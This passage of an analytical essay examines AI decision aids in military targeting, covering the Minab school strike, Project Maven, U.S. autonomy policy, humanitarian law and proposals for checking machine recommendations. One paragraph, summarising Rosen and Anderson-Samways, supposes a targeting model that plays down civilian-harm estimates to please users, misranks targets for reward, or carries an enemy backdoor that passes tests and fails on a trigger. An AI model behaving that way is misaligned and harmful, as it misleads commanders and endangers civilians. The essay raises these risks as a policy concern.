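A mistake like this can happen without anyone misreading a satellite image. A target record combines things that an image can confirm, such as a building's position and outline, with a description of its use, such as "Revolutionary Guard facility". A classifier can correctly detect a two-storey building in the right place in a new image, but this confirms only that the building exists, not that the Guard uses it.

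Checking the image may even make the record more misleading, because an officer who sees last week's picture beside a ten-year-old description may assume that both are recent. The F-14 label on the Vincennes similarly misled officers because it appeared beside an accurate radar track.

Descriptions go out of date at a rate that has nothing to do with the quality of image recognition. Suppose that one listed site in 200 changes its use each year. After nine years, the share with a false description is

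1 − 0.995⁹ ≈ 4.4 per cent,

or about 44 sites in a list of 1,000. Many would have become empty or passed to another military unit, but some would be clinics, homes or schools. A classifier that never made a mistake about what an image contained would leave all 44 descriptions in place unless someone also used it to ask what each building was for.

A wrong description can also make a bad target appear to serve the commander's intent. Centcom wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on its list, so a site labelled as the Guard's fitted that intent well. An officer or a language model could have interpreted the intent correctly and still recommended striking the school.

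Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they have already caught some anomalies. This should help if the software has access to the contrary evidence. It could not have found the analyst's 2019 note without a connection to the system that held it. The new functions also give officers some justification for an expectation that was false in February, so officers will need to know which kinds of error the functions miss.

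New detections can raise the same problem of meaning, as one did during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but an officer had to decide quickly, during a raid, whether the men in it were a threat.

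### Options that never reach the commander

Talbert (2026) is a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command. In *The Triage Trap*, he warns of a trap in which software determines which options reach the commander, so whatever it filters out plays no part in the decision.

Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. A commander in the triage trap sees only one target and can only approve or reject it. Talbert does not count the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as examples of the trap, because the crews could see the evidence against the system's labels but gave it too little weight.

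The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose that the best option reaches the commander 80 per cent of the time, and that when it does he chooses it 95 per cent of the time. He then ends up with the best option in

0.80 × 0.95 = 76 per cent

of cases. Training him to choose perfectly would raise this only to 80 per cent. Any larger improvement has to come from changing what the software shows him. Warning him about automation bias would not help with the missing options, because he cannot be sceptical about something he has never seen.

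Talbert saw a small example in a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team was using AI to monitor hotel security cameras for a member of the opposing team. The man slipped out of a side door with his head down, in a simple disguise. The software gave that camera's feed a lower priority and promoted higher-confidence matches from elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk. The software had directed people's attention to the wrong cameras without malfunctioning in any obvious way.

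An enemy can exploit this. Talbert cites public reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons, and the attacking side lost about half its forces. He admits that details are limited.

Human staffs have always filtered information too. Nobody gives a general every report from the field, and the brigade staff in the river example presented only a few courses of action. Talbert accepts that the pressures are old and considers the trap more an institutional problem than a software one. Still, software changes the filtering in at least two ways. A commander can ask a staff officer what else he considered, but it is harder to learn this from a software ranking. A whole command using the same ranking will also overlook the same things, while officers tend to differ in what they miss.

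Minab fits Talbert's description only partly. The possibility that the building was a school seems never to have reached the people who approved the strike, which is the kind of disappearance he describes. But an ordinary gap between two databases filtered it out. That gap dated from 2019 or earlier, and a headquarters working on paper could have made the same mistake. Maven probably contributed by moving the record quickly through a process in which people assumed that somebody, or the software, had already checked it.

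The size of the target list also complicates Talbert's argument. Commanders had more than a thousand targets on the first day of the war, so the software hardly left them short of things to strike, but they may have lacked an alternative account of each one. A second explanation of the school building might have saved it, which a longer list of targets would not have done.

### The military's case for speed and data

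Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Centcom from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his headquarters often left "a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts to process it. He favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people.

Minab partly supports this argument. The analyst's note from 2019 was the sort of information Votel describes, and software that found it and put it beside the target record might have saved the school. A better-connected Maven would have been safer than the one Centcom had, and possibly safer than a staff searching by hand. Accurate data also helps with ordinary military failures. Manson says the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan left officers frustrated that American forces had enormous firepower but could not always direct it to the right place.

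Delay also carries a military risk, because a mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away while a lawyer is reviewing the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, says that AI helps his staff sift vast amounts of information quickly, while people make the final decision on what to strike. Centcom has said that some processes that used to take hours or days now take seconds.

These benefits depend on what officers do with the time they save. If software cuts the preparation of a target from an hour to five minutes, a staff can spend the other 55 minutes checking that target or preparing eleven more. In the first days of the Iran war, the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault encouraged staffs to prepare more targets. There was also less reason to hurry with this site than with a launcher, because the building had stood in the same place for about a decade and would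 still have been there the following week. However, striking it later would have given up surprise if it really had been a naval facility.

David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. He thinks the standard that matters is whether people retain appropriate judgement over the use of force. By Cooper's account, AI supported the kill chain in the Iran campaign rather than controlling it, but the campaign still struck a school. Whether a person approved the strike is therefore too weak a test unless "appropriate judgement" also covers what that person knew. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough.

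### Somalia before and after Maven

If better data makes strikes more accurate, we might expect civilian harm to fall after a force adopts Maven. Shabibi looked for such a fall in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and published the results in November 2026. Maven reached the American special forces there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side, except the deaths per strike, which are calculated here.

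| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 or so.

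Even the rise in harm per strike is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The two shares differ by about 6 percentage points. If each strike counts as an independent event, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −4 to 17 points, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

The larger difficulty is that other things changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. The looser rules could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. Strikes were also rising before Maven could have had much effect. According to a January 2018 article in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive, the United States carried out at least 161 strikes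 in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number in the year before. Maven was in use in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

The casualty counts are disputed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that U.S. Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, although its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. Airwars' minimum figures are probably closer to the truth than the official count, but they depend on local reports, which may have become more or less complete as the fighting changed.

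The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused any of the deaths. It does count against a strong version of the military's case, that the software makes strikes so much more precise that civilian harm falls whatever else changes. A weaker version could still be true, because harm might have risen further without Maven. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed.

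The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so researchers have to compare whole periods. If it released that information, they could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to account for the difficulty of each strike, because commanders may have used Maven for harder cases, such as moving vehicles in crowded places. Strikes with Maven might then kill more civilians on average even if the software made each one safer.

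## Rules on human judgment and their gap for decision aids

Deptula's standard of appropriate judgement resembles the one in the main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense first issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and released the current version in January 2023. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Whether it covers software like Maven, which doesn't fire weapons itself, depends on what counts as part of a weapon system.

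### What the directive requires of a weapon

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has selected is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley and attacks whatever matches its description of a tank is autonomous.

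The directive does not specify the "appropriate" level of judgment or require a person to approve each shot. An officer might exercise enough judgment by choosing the valley and hours in which a drone may attack. Other requirements are more specific. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or go back to the operator. This limit expresses a small part of the commander's intent in a form that engineers can test. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's displays.

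Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. The second exemption fits Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes.

The directive bans no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a decision flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the revision made the policy clearer without changing much of its substance. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

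### The argument that recommendations escape the rules

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. They think such systems have escaped scrutiny because officials assume that human judgement remains intact if a person makes the final decision. They reply that the software has already shaped the decision by the time it reaches that person.

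They illustrate this with a target that is about to move. An analyst asks the system for new strike options using only the aircraft already overhead, and the system suggests a weapon with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the extra harm to civilians. This is a real human decision, but the software supplied the options and the estimate, and careful weighing will not correct the estimate if it is wrong.

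The estimate could be wrong for reasons that ordinary software testing might miss. A model might learn to play down civilian harm because its users prefer low numbers. It could rank easily confirmed targets above more important ones because training rewarded it for them. An enemy could tamper with it so that it behaves well in tests and fails when a particular trigger appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have seen such failures in experiments, but argue only that they could plausibly occur in operations.

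They want the Pentagon to amend the directive in four ways. A named person would answer for each engagement in which AI proposed the target. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Systems would keep readable records of their reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they already review weapons.

The gap is real but narrower than the memo suggests. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software finds and identifies targets and points them out to an operator, so it covers a targeting aid built into a tank. It probably does not cover the same software running on a headquarters' computers, although an officer may rely on it just as heavily. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply in both places, but they are much more general.

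### What Washington changed in 2026

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version appears to have come out by late November.

CSIS wants the definition to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for a more modest update. The CSIS approach could bring Maven under the directive. As long as a person selected each target, the chain would count as semi-autonomous and would still skip the senior review, but it would have to meet the requirements on testing and displays.

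In April the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which U.S. forces choose what to attack, without announcing it. This change affects decision aids more directly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them.

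The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This reply is about current practice, so it does not contradict the chapter, which is about what may follow.

Congress has done less about recommendations than about testing. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team that will develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

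The same article describes a Pentagon policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to drop its contractual limits. Where contracts no longer contain such limits, restrictions on military use depend more on the law.

### The duties of the person who approves an attack

International humanitarian law applies regardless of what the directive covers. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they are still bound by customary law, which arises from the accepted practice of states. Customary law requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians.

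Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision aids do more than assist. Using the reports from Gaza as their case, they argue that these systems now help to identify, select and nominate targets, and can exclude people from legally significant decisions. They attribute this to cognitive bias, system error and speed, which can affect each of the approving commander's duties in different ways.

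The treaty requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian. If they doubt the status of something normally civilian, such as a house or school, they must presume that it is civilian. A decision aid's recommendation can help with this check if it rests on separate evidence. But an officer who compares a proposed target with the database it came from has only checked that the software copied the entry correctly.

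Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report a former U.S. intelligence analyst's account of such a database. He said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went much longer without review and that senior officials accepted this. If he is right, the stale record behind the strike in Minab was a foreseeable result of how the institution worked.

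Much depends on the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If twenty people split the checking and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each target. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for a headquarters that chose the pace itself than for a crew under missile attack.

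Commanders must also take precautions to reduce harm to civilians. They have to choose weapons and timing with this in mind, give a warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An officer whose screen shows only one weapon and one time may approve them without learning that a smaller bomb would be available in an hour. Calling off an attack also depends on new information reaching someone who can still stop it, which may not happen if an analyst corrects the file after approval and the software alerts nobody.

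Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate the harm, but deciding what is excessive is a judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The estimate may also take the target's label for granted. Suppose the system expects a strike on a missile launcher to kill four bystanders, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the launcher is really a lorry carrying six farm workers. The expected number of civilian deaths is then

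4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6,

and there is also a one-in-ten chance that the strike gains nothing. A commander who sees only the 4 is weighing the wrong figures. Nor may she treat the doubt as a mere discount on the value of the target, because she has to do what she feasibly can to resolve it first.

Lawyers judge a commander's decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander. In the *Galić* case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. The standard excuses honest mistakes that a careful officer could have made, and what others learned afterwards does not count against the officer.

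To meet it, a commander has to know something about her source. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information on how a system was trained and tested, and on its risks. Without this information, she can learn little from a label marked "90 per cent". It could mean that nine in ten such labels were correct in similar terrain, or only that the model produced a high score.

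Woodcock and Dorsey fear that the standard will slip. If most commanders approve targets within a minute, a minute may begin to look reasonable, and investigators may excuse mistakes they would once have condemned. So far this is a warning rather than a finding, and it is not inevitable, because a court or an inquiry can decide that a common practice was careless.

### International texts on military AI

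The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on endorsing states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits, judge it in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. It covers decision aids as well as weapons. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is not binding, and a state can meet its wording by training officers who still have no time to check anything.

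The United Nations' group of experts works on a narrower subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A system whose targets a person approves one by one would therefore not fit that description.

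By September 2026 the draft referred to preventing and mitigating bias, and to weapons that are predictable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep this language. "Bias" is broader than "automation bias" because it can refer to skewed data as well as to an operator who trusts the system too much. The declaration is therefore more precise about the operator, but the draft has some chance of becoming binding.

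The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the draft to do more than repeat existing law. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude buildings that soldiers are only using. The paper gives the example of a target that had returned to purely civilian use before the strike. A decision aid with an old record can also treat such a target as military, but the proposed limit would not apply to decision aids.

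In November a review conference gave the experts two more years and left open whether the result will be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The experts should recommend a legal form in 2028. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported regulation and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, but it also concerned autonomous weapons.

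The General Assembly dealt with military AI more broadly in Resolution 80/58 of December 2025, adopted by 167 votes to 5 according to the UN's record. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia opposed the text in committee. The resolution called for informal talks and a factual summary, and placed no duties on commanders. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) describes the June talks in Geneva as the first such gathering under UN auspices. No new resolution on military AI in general appears to have followed by late November.

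| Text | Binding? | Whom it covers | Systems that only recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, as an internal order | U.S. Department of Defense | Mostly outside, unless part of a weapon |
| Humanitarian law | Yes | Treaty parties; under customary law, all states | Covered through the attacker's duties |
| Political Declaration | No | States that endorse it | Covered |
| UN experts' draft | Not yet decided | States that accept the eventual instrument | Outside |
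| Resolution 80/58 | No | UN member states | Covered, but it only arranged talks |

### One approval in ninety seconds

Governments that oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons can point out that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. The argument is stronger for decision aids, since a person still approves the attack. An officer has the same duties whether the information came from a spy, a map or a language model. Rules written for today's software could also be out of date within a few years. A commander is responsible for what her headquarters does, so she cannot shift the blame to a machine.

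Suppose a colonel has ninety seconds to approve a strike on a lorry that is about to drive away. Her screen labels it a missile launcher with 90 per cent confidence, predicts four civilian deaths and offers one bomb. The label is based on drone video and a radio intercept, both held in a system she cannot open.

Existing law is fairly clear about what she should do, so no new treaty is needed. A call to the analyst who has the video might take thirty seconds, so it is feasible and she has to make it. If nobody answers and she has no other support for the label, she should let the lorry go, unless the danger it poses is so pressing that a reasonable commander would act on what she has.

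But suppose she approves without calling, and the lorry was carrying farm workers. Her state may have broken the duty to verify, and it is responsible for what its forces do even if no individual committed a crime. Convicting her would be much harder if she honestly believed the label. Writing about Minab, Woodcock and Dorsey argue that commanders should have known of the risk because analysts had flagged it. But an analyst's note in another database is better evidence of what the institution knew than of what a particular commander knew.

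Command responsibility may not fill this gap. It makes a superior criminally liable if he knew or should have known about his subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If the colonel made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for her general to answer for, and software cannot commit one. The general's superiors can still remove him for running his headquarters this way, but they may choose not to.

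Rosen and Anderson-Samways are right that the current rules treat similar risks differently. If a drone had selected the lorry by itself, the directive would have required realistic testing and displays that its operators could understand. Because the colonel pressed a button, those requirements may not have applied to the software that produced the label, even though she added no check of her own.

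Some of their amendments would help her more than others. Naming an accountable officer would change little, because she already approved the strike, and it could leave her with the blame for a system she could not inspect. A record of the model's reasoning would be more useful to investigators than to someone with ninety seconds to decide, and it might not reflect what actually produced the label. A duty to review each target carefully would help if it required her to refuse approval when she could not carry out that review. The legal review could help most if, before the system entered service, the lawyers asked whether approving officers would be able to see the evidence.

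The decisions that left her without the video were probably made months earlier by the people who bought the software, connected the databases and set the pace of approvals. Humanitarian law can apply to some of these decisions because it places duties on those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. However, courts and inquiries usually examine such decisions only after people have died, while a directive can require changes before the first strike.

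A rule that nobody may approve an attack without opening the evidence would need exceptions. It would have had little downside at Minab, but an incoming missile could kill a Patriot crew while they reviewed the evidence.

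## Proposals for better-founded trust

Officers can check a classifier's label against the evidence more easily than they can check a plan. Pfaff (2026), a philosopher and retired colonel at the U.S. Army War College, therefore argues in *Fighting with Data* that a good track record can justify trust in a classifier, but not in a system that drafts plans or interprets the enemy's intentions.

### What a track record can support

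One common approach justifies trust in software with four kinds of evidence: tests of whether the model is correct, its performance in varied conditions, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Pfaff accepts this for a classifier, whose answers people can check. But even the outcome of a plan is weak evidence of its quality, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may rest on bad reasoning.

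Pfaff's historical example is Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant left his supply lines behind, moved between two enemy forces and crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat, all against the accepted principles of the time. Vicksburg fell, but Pfaff concedes that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure, and the outcome does not show whether he was.

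Many outcomes would be better evidence than one, but wars rarely supply enough. Suppose plans normally succeed half the time, and a headquarters wants to know whether a new system has raised the rate to 60 per cent. It would need about 190 comparable operations to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test. The enemy would probably have changed his methods long before the headquarters had carried out that many.

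Still, the line between classifiers and plans is less sharp than Pfaff suggests. He mentions a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was responding to snow in the background, so its record didn't show how well it would classify pictures taken in summer. And a plan contains many small predictions that turn out true or false, such as that the march will take four hours or that the enemy will reach the ford by noon. A staff can record these over dozens of plans. If about 80 of every 100 predictions to which the software gives an 80 per cent chance come true, the staff has a reason to rely on its forecasts, but still has no evidence that the software weighs hours against casualties as the commander would.

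### Three kinds of fit

Pfaff's alternative comes from philosophers who treat knowledge as something that helps an organism cope with its surroundings. A mosquito, for example, knows very little, but its senses suit how it lives. Pfaff would similarly judge a whole headquarters, including its people, software and data, by how well it suits the fight it is in.

He imagines sensors detecting enemy armoured vehicles in a valley, spaced too far apart for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Software flags the pattern, and the staff has to work out what it means.

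**Representational fit** is how accurately and intelligibly the system portrays the situation. It includes practical matters, such as whether the system needs radio signals so strong that the enemy can locate the headquarters. For the detection of unusual patterns, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of flagged patterns that are real anomalies) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the software flags):

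F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose testers hide 20 unusual formations in an exercise. The software raises 25 flags, and 15 of them are right. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. A second system that raises 16 flags, 12 of them right, has the same F1 score. But it misses eight formations instead of five and raises four false alarms instead of ten. A commander who fears an ambush would want the first system, and one with few analysts might want the second, so even with F1 scores the user must still choose between them.

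**Inferential fit** is how well people and software form and test explanations together. Pfaff proposes that operators list the rival explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. They would then check the leading explanation against what they know about the wider campaign. In the invented example below, about the vehicles in the valley, +1 means the explanation fits the evidence and −1 means it conflicts with it.

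| Evidence | Feint | Guarding air defences | Nothing unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, irregular spacing | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Radar signals nearby | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| No supply lorries | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A feint comes out ahead, but if the operators triple the weight of the radar signals, guarding air defences wins by 3 to 2. An exercise could test this scoring, because the officers playing the enemy can write down their real intention beforehand. Testers could then compare how often staffs with and without the software rank the true explanation first. Because a score that depends on who gives it is a poor basis for trust, they should also have two teams score the same evidence separately.

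**Adaptive fit** is how well the system learns from results and changes its recommendations. Pfaff would repeat all the scores in each decision cycle and look at the trend. To test this, the officers playing the enemy could start using decoys halfway through an exercise. Testers would count how many cycles pass before the recommendations change, and check whether the system offers new options or only reranks the old ones.

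### Can anyone measure fit?

Testers can calculate a system's F1 score whenever they know the right answers, and they can time how long it takes to adjust to decoys. Other proposed measures are ratings by the people who use the system, which is a problem if those people already trust it too much. Pfaff would judge intelligibility partly by whether the output leads to what commanders and staff consider effective action, so officers with automation bias would give a bad system high marks.

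The same problem affects "cognitive resonance", a measure that Pfaff takes from two other researchers. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations. Some match is desirable because a plan should serve the commander's aims. But a system that always recommended what the commander expected would score close to 1, and one that proposed Grant's march to a cautious general would score badly. Testers would have to separate agreement about aims from agreement about facts, and reward only agreement about aims.

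Pfaff also concedes that nobody can fully assess a decision until it has been carried out, which partly brings back the difficulty he began with. He answers that a headquarters needs only a better fit than its enemy's, and that trends over many cycles are more informative than a single result. This is a fair answer for artillery targeting, where a staff may go through many cycles in a day, but a much weaker one for a campaign plan that a staff writes once.

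He spent four years observing the XVIII Airborne Corps' experiments with AI targeting, but he presents the measures as proposals and reports no results from using them. They may be most useful before a war, for finding out what a particular headquarters tends to get wrong. They are less useful to an officer who has to judge a single recommendation.

### Tools that make the user stop

For that officer, some researchers propose deliberate friction, software that makes her think before she can approve. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two such tools, after distinguishing a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence against it. In the strong form, she sees the evidence but follows the system anyway because she thinks it is more reliable than she is. An officer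 shows the weak form if she approves a strike on a lorry without opening the drone video. She shows the strong form if she watches the video, recognises farm workers and still approves the strike because the software is usually right.

A reflection machine asks users questions about the advice they get from other software. When the software recommends a target, the machine might ask what else could explain the evidence or which circumstances the recommendation leaves out. Researchers first developed the idea for doctors. Jovchevski and colleagues think users are less likely to defer to the machine because it gives no answers of its own. That seems right, although its questions can still direct users' attention to the wrong thing.

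A defeater presents a reason to doubt the output. It can cast doubt on the basis of a recommendation, for instance by showing that the underlying record is six years old, or it can provide evidence for a different conclusion, such as a public map that labels the building a school. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer the second kind for countering automation bias because it shows the user the contrary evidence.

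Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both tools. Users may answer the questions as a formality, as they do with many checklists. Too many defeaters can overload users or lead them to ignore all warnings. Both tools also take time, so Jovchevski and colleagues recommend them for tasks without severe time pressure. In military operations, they would place the tools at particular decision points, including some before a mission starts.

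### The evidence for friction

Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical case and report no experiment of their own, so the support for these tools is mostly indirect. They cite a 1992 flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. Contrary evidence on the instruments did not stop most pilots who used the automated checklist, so a defeater probably has to be much harder to miss than a dial.

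A simpler way to encourage people to check a machine's advice is to tell them beforehand that they will have to account for their decisions. Skitka and colleagues found that this reduced errors of both commission and omission, but only when people were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. People who were accountable for a separate tracking task made more errors. Accountability may therefore not make an officer check more carefully if her superiors praise her for the number of targets she processes. Explaining the machine's advice is an uncertain substitute, since some studies found that explanations made automation bias worse.

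In the aircraft experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran with cadets, every participant had to give an answer before seeing the advice, which added a kind of friction. A headquarters could easily copy this. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped.

A good test would record both the right advice that people reject and the wrong advice that they follow. In an invented example, an officer receives 100 nominations, 90 of them right, under four different arrangements. The defeater flags six of the ten wrong nominations and nine of the 90 right ones.

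| What the officer does | Wrong ones approved | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Grows warier and rejects ten at random | 9 | 9 |
| Rejects everything the defeater flags | 4 | 9 |
| Investigates every flag and settles it correctly | 4 | 0 |

A general question such as "Are you sure?" may produce only the result in the second row. The defeater works better because it shows the officer which nominations to doubt, and it works best when she treats a flag as a reason to investigate.

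The effect also depends on how willing users already are to follow the system. The Israeli personnel in the study whose abstract Schneier reprints were already reluctant to do so when many civilians might die, and a tool that only raised doubts might have made them more reluctant. Friction would also have little effect on people who ignore the software altogether, as participants in the Australian Army Research Centre's simulations may have done.

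### Limits, training and records

Better interfaces won't help if a unit uses the system for the wrong job. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) therefore recommends measures for units as well as individual operators. Commanders would decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a decision-support system. Operators would train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam. Units would requalify regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Each unit would also have a "responsible AI officer", similar to a safety officer, who shares new information, reports mishaps to a higher authority and records software flaws and user mistakes.

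Most of these proposals are already ordinary practice for aircraft and weapons, which makes them easier to adopt than a new theory of knowledge. They also address failures common to the earlier cases. Patriot crews in Iraq saw false tracks before the shootdowns, and officers planning the strikes on Iran expected Maven to detect stale intelligence, but it did not. A record of false tracks might have reached other batteries, and an examination could have covered what Maven does not check.

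CSET recommends that forces be ready to change a system's settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change, which could do harm if commanders do it carelessly. According to the officers who described Lavender, Israeli commanders did something like this when they lowered the score at which a person became a target, and nobody is known to have measured the error rate again. A unit should have to requalify after any such change, because the earlier tests were done with different settings.

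Incident records are biased because a strike on the wrong building may eventually produce a report, but hardly anyone files one when an officer rejects a sound target. A unit that learns only from these records will therefore tend to grow warier, whether or not it should. The responsible AI officer could correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of rejected nominations.

A clean record can mislead in the other direction. If a unit carefully reviews 300 random recommendations and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 1 per cent, since

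0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A system that was wrong once in a hundred times would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the review without a mistake. At that error rate, a headquarters that strikes 500 targets a day would make five mistaken strikes a day.

### Command instead of control

All these proposals assume that a person examines individual recommendations, which becomes harder as machines do more by themselves. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the popular standard of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They note that the United Nations' experts on autonomous weapons now refer instead to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

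Their alternative treats the person as a commander. Under mission command, she would state her intent, assign roles and responsibilities, set rules and constraints, and monitor what happens. The machine could then act within those limits without approval for every step. The researchers are mainly concerned with robots, but the same four functions apply to software that nominates targets. A commander could specify which kinds of target the software may propose, who must approve them and what it must never recommend.

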